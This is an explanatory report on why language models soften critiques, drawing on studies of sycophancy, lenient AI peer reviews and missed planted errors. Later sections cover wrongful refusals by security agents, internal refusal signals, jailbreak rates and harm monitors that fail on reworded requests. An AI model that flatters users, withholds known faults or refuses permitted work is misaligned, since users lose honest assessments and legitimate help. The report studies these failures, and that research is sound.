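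A more direct test would plant a known bug and vary the stated author. OpenAI's CriticGPT study planted bugs but did not vary the stated author. Researchers could put the startswith() hole into many functions, tell the model in half of the requests that the user wrote the function and in the other half that a stranger did, and compare how often the model reports the hole. Sharma and colleagues found that stated authorship affected feedback on arguments and poems, which gives some reason to expect the same for code.

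### Reviewers that miss planted errors

Researchers have tested models' reviews of scientific papers more thoroughly, and conference reviewers' scores provide a human baseline. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The submission deadline fell after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the papers or their reviews.

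Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. The models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group. Public copies of accepted papers usually include changes made after review, so those papers may have deserved somewhat higher scores. That doesn't explain the models' scores for rejected papers, because the models and the human reviewers read the same versions of those papers.

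Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers and left the evidence against each one in place. One kind of error changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in the introduction but left 2.25 in the results. Another changed a statement that the researchers trained and tested on separate data to say that they used the same data for both, which would undermine the whole experiment.

The models reported 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to check numbers against tables and claims against figures. Pixtral-Large caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant with a p-value of 0.08, while Qwen caught 17–28%. Neither model caught any reversed trends with the ordinary prompt, such as a claim that accuracy falls as a model gets deeper when the paper's tables show it rising.

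Poor checking explains the models' failure to report planted errors better than politeness does. Explicitly asking them to check roughly doubled the number of errors they reported, so they did leave a good deal unreported under the ordinary request. But 78% of the errors went unreported under both requests. If the models had noticed most of the errors and tactfully left them out, they should have reported most of them when asked to check. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures also described figures the models could not see. Nobody asked human reviewers to look for the planted errors, so we don't know how many they would have caught.

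The audit also tested whether the models deferred to status. Alharbi attributed the same papers to authors at highly ranked universities, to authors at invented minor ones, or to nobody. Qwen's scores averaged 7.44 for papers attributed to the prestigious authors and 7.38 for those attributed to the obscure ones, and the models found about as many errors in each case. But Alharbi never told the models that the *user* had written the paper, which is when preference training would be most likely to reward kindness.

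### Praise, scores and lists of faults

A review can list serious faults and still recommend the paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger et al., 2026) compared AI reviews of 50 ICLR 2026 papers with 192 human reviews of the same versions. It counted reviews with phrases such as "highly recommend", "suitable for publication" or "significant contribution", although the prompt did not ask the models for a decision.

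| Reviewer | Average length in words | Score for accepted papers | Score for rejected papers | Reviews that praise or recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 454 | 5.18 | 3.65 | 44 of 192 (23%) |
| GPT-5 | 3,447 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Qwen3-VL | 2,579 | 7.95 | 7.86 | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1,893 | 8.00 | 8.03 | 47 of 50 (94%) |

The last column overstates how flattering GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL were, because longer reviews have more room for such phrases. If every 454 words of human reviewing had a 23% chance of containing one, a human review as long as GPT-5's would contain at least one 86% of the time, compared with 77% at Qwen3-VL's length and 66% at Llama's. This adjustment is rough, since reviewers tend to put their praise in particular places, but with it, only Llama exceeds the human rate for reviews of the same length.

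The same phrases appeared in 30 of 31 Llama reviews of papers published in *Nature Communications*, 20 of 96 human reports and 3 of 31 GPT-5 reviews. All of these papers eventually passed peer review, so some praise was appropriate.

Human reviews contained 2.3 weaknesses for every strength, compared with 1.6 in GPT-5's reviews, 0.8 in Qwen3-VL's and 0.6 in Llama's. Llama also relied on complaints that would fit almost any machine-learning paper, such as "Limited Analysis of Hyperparameter Sensitivity". It gave rejected papers the same scores as accepted ones, so its scores were no guide to a paper's quality.

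GPT-5 did far better on substance. On the ICLR papers, it raised 52% of the weaknesses human reviewers mentioned, while a single human reviewer raised 27% of those mentioned by the others. Most of that lead disappeared when Fichtl and colleagues adjusted for the number of weaknesses in each review. Across both venues, GPT-5 covered 46% of the concerns another model classed as essential and 12% of the minor ones, so it wasn't avoiding the serious problems.

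GPT-5 still gave rejected papers an average score of 6.4, nearly three points more than human reviewers gave. This is softened critique because the score understates the papers' faults, but an author who reads the full review still learns about them. Llama's leniency is worse for the author because its reviews contain less specific criticism to act on.

Training with an AI judge might not correct this leniency. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the quality of all the reviews on a 7-point scale. It gave Llama's ICLR reviews an average of 3.5, the same as the human reviews. Using such a judge as the reward would do little to stop Llama from recommending nearly everything. GPT-5 gave its own reviews 6.7, which may partly reflect a preference for its own style.

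### Weaker papers gain the most

GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same family, was most generous to the papers that human reviewers rated lowest. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had it review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Its scores averaged 6.86, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers, even though the prompt asked it to be critical and included an example paper for each possible score.

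When human reviewers gave an ICLR paper 3.5 on average, the model gave it a higher score 98% of the time, and the average difference was 2.48 points. The model scored papers with a human average of 7.5 lower, by 0.34 points. With an acceptance threshold of 5, it would have accepted 479 of the 500 rejected ICLR papers in the sample.

This pattern reflects both leniency and a weak ability to tell papers apart. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.86 would overrate the papers at 3.5 by 3.36 points and underrate those at 7.5 by 0.64. GPT-5-mini did somewhat better than such a reviewer. The 1.16-point gap between the overall averages is therefore a better measure of its leniency than the larger gap for weak papers.

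When Zhu and colleagues told the model to act as the most critical reviewer on a programme committee and to assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed, the share of ICLR papers that received an 8 fell from 50% to 7%. Lenient scoring is therefore partly a default that a user can override. But the model now gave 73% of the papers a 6, and lowering nearly every score doesn't necessarily mean that it found more faults.

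Models may also give too much weight to how a paper describes itself. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, had three models score 58 published articles that a university department had already rated. The models' scores tracked the department's ratings about as well when the models saw only the title and abstract as when they saw the full text. The researchers conclude that the models were guessing at quality rather than evaluating it.

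All three models scored papers lowest on average when given only the title and abstract. They may have marked papers down for lacking details that appeared only in the full text, but scores still rose when the models had more of the authors' own account. One human reviewer thought a study's findings would matter only in the place where it was done, while Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that the same study "demonstrates international excellence". Langfeldt and colleagues point out that authors are unlikely to write that their findings are useless elsewhere, so a model that relies on the text has little basis for such a harsh judgement.

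### Choosing experiments well

These reviewers are all models from 2024 and 2025. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that the best current models are much better at designing experiments. It tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, including selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one GPU.

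The researchers recruited 24 human experts, with at least two attempting each problem under the same conditions and without AI help in designing experiments. The best attempt at each problem became the baseline. They then measured a model's efficiency as:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed / hours the model needed to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. That is like matching an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems, and the researchers treated this as missing data. On the other seven, its multiplier was 2.25.

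A model this good at choosing experiments probably has the knowledge to judge whether a control group is adequate, so ignorance is a less plausible explanation for a vague review. But TasteVal can't show whether the model avoids giving users unwelcome news. In that test, the model works on its own ideas, so it can drop a bad one without disappointing anyone and never has to tell a team that its result doesn't hold up.

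The model also gets feedback after every experiment, so when a bad choice produces a low score, it can try something else. A reviewer usually sees one finished study whose results look good. In the invented deception experiment, anyone trying to lower the 30% figure would count the fall to 12% as progress, and the missing control would not reduce the score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts had not attempted the harder version.

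The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result is significant, which reviewers need to do. The strongest human attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

The deception experiment has this weakness too. With 500 questions before and after training, the 18-point fall is about seven times its standard error, so an unlucky choice of questions is very unlikely to explain it. But the team trained the model only once, and a second run might have produced a much smaller fall. A good reviewer would ask for several runs as well as a control. A model that doesn't repeat its own experiments might leave the request for more runs out of its review, even if its critiques are frank.

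TASTE, a separate benchmark from Anthropic, comes closer to reviewing. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, which shows how often competent reviewers differ. However, the model does not have to explain to an author what is wrong with their proposal.

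### How the user's wording changes the answer

If a model changes its assessment when only the wording of the request changes, failing to notice the fault can't fully explain a soft critique. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by varying how users expressed themselves. The models were substantially more sycophantic when the user made a statement than when they asked a question. Sycophancy also rose steadily with the user's expressed certainty and was higher when the user wrote in the first person.

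By this account, "I'm sure this check is airtight" should produce a softer review of open_safe than "Is this check airtight?" Dubois and colleagues found that turning the user's statement into a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Programmers can easily take this precaution, though the study concerned sycophancy in general and did not measure how many bugs a review reports.

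*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that supports the result about the first person. In that study, users' opinions could override what a model had learned, whether or not the users claimed expertise, and first-person wording had a stronger effect than third-person wording.

The effect of certainty is less consistent. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as what to name a cat or which job to take, and allowed only yes or no answers. The models agreed with tentative wording ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?") 27 percentage points more often than with more confident wording ("Luna is the better choice, right?").

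Confidence did not always have that effect. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement was 24 points higher than for the plain question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with the plain question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user ended with "right?" but 14 points more often with "maybe?". Parikh suggests that newer models react to the form of the request, perhaps because developers trained them against similar wording. A model could therefore look independent in a test that always uses "right?" and still defer to a hesitant user.

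Neither cat name is wrong, so agreeing isn't a mistake. Part of the gap may also come from reading "maybe?" as asking only whether Luna *might* be better. Still, Parikh's results provide a little evidence about training. In four families of open models, the difference between "maybe?" and "right?" appeared only after pre-training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the extra agreement after "I've settled on Luna" grew from 19 to 42 points during preference training.

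### Separating the causes

A model may write a lenient review because the reward favoured gentleness, because SFT taught it to imitate polite reviews, because it relied on the paper's own account, or because it missed the fault. The peer-review studies tested only finished models, so their results can't separate the effect of the reward from that of SFT.

These studies suggest that critiques are soft partly because models miss faults and partly because they trust the text. The models in Alharbi's study overlooked most errors even when told to check. The small models in the code study gave way most when told, as a fact rather than as the user's opinion, that a tool had already approved the code. Praise for the rigour of a paper's experiments made up 40% of the strengths GPT-5-mini listed, compared with 29% of those listed by human reviewers.

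Imitation of real peer reviews is a poor explanation for soft critiques, because human reviewers listed more weaknesses for each strength than any of Fichtl and colleagues' three models did. SFT on warm, machine-written answers is a more plausible explanation. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a *Nature* study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher as finding that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

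GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout both went through preference training, but GPT-5 produced a long list of real concerns while Llama recommended nearly every paper. Preference training therefore doesn't always produce reviews like Llama's, but the two models differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show whether their rewards caused the difference in their reviews.

Researchers could separate the four causes by changing one thing at a time.

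| Possible cause | What to change | Result if this cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the fault | Ask for an ordinary review, then for every fault the model can find | The model leaves the fault out both times |
| Trusting the paper | Keep the methods and data but remove the authors' favourable claims | The model reports more faults without the claims |
| Imitating polite reviews | Train copies of one pre-trained model on polite or blunt example reviews | The copy trained on polite examples reports fewer faults |
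| Reward for gentleness | Train copies of one SFT model on ratings from authors or from independent experts | The copy trained on authors' ratings reports fewer faults |

Suppose an SFT model mentions the missing control group in 50 of 100 reviews of the deception experiment. After preference training, a copy trained on authors' ratings mentions it in 25, and a copy trained on independent experts' ratings mentions it in 55. The copies differ only in who rated the answers, so the ratings caused the gap. If both copies had fallen to 25, the cause would more likely be something the two runs share, such as a preference for shorter answers.

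Varying the stated author would then show whether the copy trained on authors' ratings had become gentler with everyone or only with users who say the study is their own. Researchers can already run this kind of controlled comparison on an open model, as Blank and colleagues' label swap with OLMo 3 shows. They would need to add studies with planted design faults and count how many each review left out.

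## Is the ability to critique lost or only withheld?

A model that stops giving frank reviews may still be able to write them. In that case, a better prompt or a modest change in training could bring them back. If training has damaged the ability, the developer has to teach it again.

In theory, preference training only withholds critique, because the ideal trained model can make the base policy's answers less likely but never impossible. Filters also only withhold it. Jordan distinguishes a filter on the request, the model's own refusal, and a filter on the finished answer. A filter on the finished answer blocks a review that the model has already written.

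### Recovering a rare review

Suppose preference training has cut the share of frank reviews of open_safe from 40% to 3.2%, as in the earlier example at β = 3. If a programmer asks for n separate reviews, the chance that at least one is frank is:

1 − (1 − 0.032)^n

This gives 28% for 10 reviews and 95% for 92. The programmer could run the function on every path named in the reviews and keep a review whose path works. A research team has no such test for a missing control group, so someone would have to read the reviews and recognise the good one.

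Changing the request may work better than repeating it, because the formula for the ideal model applies to each prompt separately. A gentle answer may earn more reward than a frank one when the prompt is "What do you think of my function?", and a frank answer may earn more when it is "List every input that defeats this check." The CriticGPT study fits this idea, since ordinary ChatGPT caught many planted bugs when the prompt asked only for problems.

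A probability above zero can still be too small to matter. In the earlier example with Anthropic's very weak 2022 penalty, a 40% share of reviews would in theory fall to about one in 33,000.

Real training can also harm one behaviour while teaching another, because it changes weights that the model uses for many purposes. The formula doesn't allow for this. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to decline both harmful questions and questions beyond their knowledge. The models scored substantially worse on general ability and factual questions when safety training came first, but kept both abilities when it came second.

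This experiment involved refusals, not reviews, but it suggests that the order of training can determine how much useful behaviour survives. The lower scores don't prove that the models lost knowledge, and Son and colleagues suspect that the training made them less inclined to answer in general.

### Small losses in long tasks

An AI agent looking for a security flaw has to open the right files, find the faulty function, trace how input reaches it, confirm the problem and write it up. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, and the agent succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it completes the task about 90% of the time. If training lowers the success rate to 90% per step, the agent completes the task only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

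If the agent noticed each failure and retried that step once, its success rate would return to 99% per step and 90% overall. But an omission produces no error message. An agent that writes "edge cases" instead of naming /safedir_backup will probably carry on to the next step. A test of single questions could therefore miss a loss that ruins long tasks.

### An experiment with security agents

David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, tested whole tasks of this kind. They wrote 30 small vulnerability-analysis tasks with known defects, divided equally among five types:

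- finding the faulty function
- checking whether an attacker could reach it
- proving that the bug can occur
- confirming that a patch works
- writing a report

The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment where they could read files and run commands but were not allowed to interact with outside systems.

The researchers tested four open models, each paired with a version that third parties had modified to refuse less. Every version attempted each task five times, for 300 runs per pair. The standard Gemma 4 31B also did the tasks with two other prompts, bringing the total to 1,500 runs.

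An automatic check determined whether each run succeeded. A separate grounding score gave one point each for reading the right file, naming that file, naming the right function or other symbol, naming the type of problem, and citing evidence from the code.

| Model | Success, standard | Success, less restricted | Grounding, standard | Grounding, less restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 3.27 | 3.91 |
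| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 1.64 | 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 2.80 | 0.21 |

The less-restricted Gemma 31B succeeded in 21 of 150 runs, and the standard version in one. For Qwen and Llama, the standard version did better. The standard Qwen had 8 successes and the less-restricted version had 3, a difference that could easily be chance. The less-restricted Llama mostly failed because it couldn't use the tools properly. This happened in 124 of its 150 runs, compared with 35 for the standard version.

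The less-restricted version of Gemma 31B named the right function or other symbol in 81% of runs, compared with 41% for the standard version. Neither version refused in any run, so a test that counted refusals would have found no difference between them.

One task closely resembled open_safe. The standard model read the right file and wrote a plausible report, but placed the flaw in the function read_user_file when it was in open_user_file. The less-restricted version named the correct function, identified the flaw as path traversal (using a file path to escape the permitted directory), and traced it to how the code joined pieces of text. The standard model's error looks more like a mistake than tact, though its report would be about as useless to a programmer as a softened review.

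Telling the standard Gemma 31B that the work was local, authorised and defensive didn't help, and it failed all 150 runs with that prompt. In the study of students defending a network, such statements seemed to increase refusals, but here the model never refused.

No model solved any of the tasks that required proving a bug or verifying a patch. Inability is a simpler explanation than withholding, because if the standard models had the skill for these tasks, at least some of the less-restricted versions should have succeeded.

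### Four conditions for blaming alignment

David and Gervais set four conditions that a result must meet before they would say that safety training specifically suppresses security work:

1. The less-restricted version succeeds more often on the same tasks.
2. The standard model refuses more, holds back more actions or leaves out more security-specific details.
3. The standard model fails at steps that security work requires, and not just because of general trouble with planning or tools.
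4. Ordinary coding tasks don't show a similar gap.

Both Gemma pairs meet the first condition. The five runs of each task are not independent, but the gap is still unlikely to be due to chance when each task counts as a single unit (p = 0.02 for the 31B pair and 0.03 for the 26B pair).

The 31B runs had no refusals, so the second condition depends on what the reports left out. The third depends on labels for where each run went wrong, and these labels are unreliable. Two language-model reviewers relabelled a sample of 120 Gemma runs and agreed with the original labels only 37% and 47% of the time.

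The Gemma result clearly fails the fourth condition. The researchers also gave every model 20 ordinary coding tasks in two sets, with tasks such as fixing parsing errors and wrong branch conditions.

| Model | Tasks | Success, standard | Success, less restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 12 everyday bugs | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 standard exercises | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12 everyday bugs | 0.0% | 51.7% |
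| Gemma 4 26B | 8 standard exercises | 0.0% | 25.0% |

These gaps are larger than the 13 and 11 percentage point gaps on security tasks, so the experiment gives no sign that the standard Gemma models were holding back on security in particular.

A score of zero on simple repairs is also surprisingly low for models of this size, and suggests that something in the setup put the standard versions at a disadvantage. When tool commands had to follow a strict format, the standard 31B model failed to use the tools properly in all 50 runs, while the less-restricted version failed in only one. David and Gervais then eliminated these failures with a controller that repaired common mistakes. The standard model still solved none of the 50, compared with 10 for the less-restricted version, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

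Preference training could still be the cause even though the fourth condition isn't met. If it made Gemma vaguer about code in general, ordinary coding would suffer too. The study can't test this because its less-restricted versions are altered copies of the finished models, not the models as they were before preference training, so they probably keep most of its effects.

The alterations may also have changed more than refusals. Llama's trouble with tools shows how much an altered copy can lose, and Gemma's copies may have gained something unrelated to safety. David and Gervais therefore describe the pairs as empirical probes rather than clean causal comparisons.

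### Judging a request harmful and declining it

A model may refuse to review open_safe because it mistakes the request for an attack, or it may judge the request harmless and refuse anyway. Researchers have looked for this difference in models' activations.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations at two points: the end of the user's request, and the end of the fixed formatting that follows it, just before the reply. At the first point, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the second, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. When the model refused a harmless request, its activations tended to group with those for other harmless requests at the first point and with those for other refusals at the second.

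The researchers then added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" after harmless requests. Pushing the activations in the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them in the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

This test has a weakness, because "No" can be a kind of refusal. A reader pointed this out under the researchers' post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may produce the words of a refusal without representing a real decision to decline.

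Later work supports the separation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a cosine of at most 0.10 between the two signals in every layer of a multilingual model, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a medical model that showed signs of concern while reading 11 of the 14 unsafe requests it refused and none of 20 harmless ones. The model showed the same signs for six harmful requests that it then answered, so concern alone did not predict refusal.

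Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, examined when models acquire each signal. They compared 18 pre-trained models with their finished versions, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. To measure how strongly an internal state favours refusing, they converted it into a score z for each possible next token and calculated:

refusal score = ln(sum of e^z over refusal words) − ln(sum of e^z over compliance words)

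They then measured how much each component of the model changed this score. If a component raises the score by 3 on harmful requests and by 0.5 on harmless ones, it contributes 2.5 to refusing harmful requests in particular.

The pre-trained models already distinguished harmful from harmless requests, and later training didn't systematically improve this. In all 18 pairs, the MLPs (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) pushed more strongly towards refusal on harmful requests after the later training. In six reasoning models, this push stayed weak during reasoning and became strong only at the start of the answer.

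These findings suggest that later training changes how a model acts on its judgement of harm more than it changes the judgement itself, which is encouraging for recovering the ability to critique. But the finished models had been through both SFT and preference training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Recognising a harmful request is also a much simpler skill than finding a flaw in an experiment.

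Recognising harm and refusing are not completely separate. Weng and colleagues found stronger signs that models perceived harm in harmless requests they refused than in harmless ones they answered, though the signs were weaker than for typical harmful requests. Wrongful refusals may therefore stem partly from misreading the request. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that refusal in an OLMo model depended on a narrow signal of harm, while the model's moral judgements drew on much more information. If this carries over to code, a model could understand that a programmer is protecting users and still refuse because the request mentions an attack.

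Son and colleagues found that refusing and not knowing also overlap in models' activations. They built 213 sets of matched questions and trained simple classifiers on those activations. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals could also identify questions beyond the model's knowledge, with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained to recognise questions beyond the model's knowledge identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, not far above guessing. If a model reviewer says "I can't tell whether this check is safe", that is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge, since refusals and admissions of ignorance may partly come from the same internal processes.

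### Does the model register the flaw?

Most of this research concerns refusals. For a softened review, it matters more whether the model's activations contain information about a flaw the review left out.

A model's activations often contain information relevant to a critique. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could detect vulnerable code from a model's activations. One of the study's prompts describes path traversal, the kind of flaw in open_safe. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) cites earlier work in which activations correlated strongly with whether a program passed its tests.

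However, such a classifier learns from labelled examples, so it may rely on patterns the model never uses when writing a review. The evidence that critique is withheld would be stronger if the signal were equally clear in reviews that mention the flaw and reviews that omit it.

Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence. When Alharbi told the models to check papers carefully, they reported some errors that their ordinary reviews had left out, but they still did not report most of the planted errors.

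### Recovering critique without weakening safety

If judging harm and refusing are partly separate processes in a model, developers might be able to reduce wrongful refusals without making it more helpful to attackers. Adjusting refusal as a whole is too crude to do this.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found different internal directions for 11 categories of refusal, including safety, missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. Strengthening almost any of these directions made three models refuse nearly all requests, harmful or harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models refused, for example with a moral objection or a confused reply.

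*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied wrongful refusals in Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as translating or decrypting sensitive text. Weakening refusal with the same change for every task reduced proper refusals more than wrongful ones. Changes tailored to each task eliminated the wrongful refusals and kept more of the proper ones. Code review is also a recognisable task, so a tailored change might work there, but the paper did not test it.

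How well refusals of harmful requests can be separated from refusals of harmless ones may depend on the original training. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied the MLP weights of safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They tested the resulting models on requests that only the safety-trained model had refused. One refused 19 of 30 harmful requests but also 11 of 30 harmless ones. Another refused 21 of 30 harmful requests and no harmless ones, but it was tested on only five harmless requests.

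A developer can also change the prompt instead of the weights. Weng and colleagues built a system called Sentinel that reads the signals for harm and refusal before the model answers. Depending on what it detects, Sentinel adds a reminder to be safe, a reminder to be helpful, both or neither. The researchers tested it with eight models on jailbreaks that had previously worked and harmless requests that the models had refused.

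| Reminder | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 88.7% |
| Always be helpful | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Always be safe | 30.5% | 85.2% |
| Chosen by Sentinel | 35.2% | 55.7% |

The models could respond to many harmless requests they had been refusing, since they did so when reminded to be helpful. Sentinel recovered slightly more of these responses than the reminder did and blocked far more jailbreaks. But the models still refused more than half of these harmless requests, and the test didn't measure how good the recovered answers were.

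*HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties a model's signals for harm and refusal more closely together. The method made models more resistant to jailbreaks without increasing over-refusal. It could help a security reviewer if the model judges harm correctly, but if the model mistakes a working path in a code review for an attack, the closer tie could make it refuse more firmly.

The main reason for caution comes from Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They confirmed in 15 models that the signal at the end of a request is largely independent of the decision to refuse, but it detected harm poorly when they reworded requests to disguise what they were. They set each detector to flag as many harmless requests as the model refused. The monitor Zhao and colleagues proposed, which reads this signal, then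 caught 23% of the harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals.

The same monitor caught 44% when it read the activations just before the reply. But at that point it mostly tracked the model's decision to refuse, so it would tend to repeat the model's mistakes. Part of the gain also came from refusals that the researchers' phrase search had missed.

Detectors trained on many examples did much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that sounded alarming, like the question about killing a Linux process. But at the setting that achieved this, one detector flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused only 4% of them. A developer who relied on that detector to recover security reviews could block other legitimate requests.

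Removing refusals carried a risk in David and Gervais's experiment, where the less-restricted Gemma 26B attempted at least one unsafe action in 5.3% of runs and the less-restricted Llama in 3.3%. They recommend keeping safety training but putting more of the protection around the agent, by limiting its tools, isolating its workspace and checking its final report. An agent could then demonstrate the vulnerability in open_safe on a private copy and report it in full, while the sandbox would keep it from trying the same path on someone else's server. These limits wouldn't stop a user from misusing the report, so the developer would still have to decide who can use such an agent.
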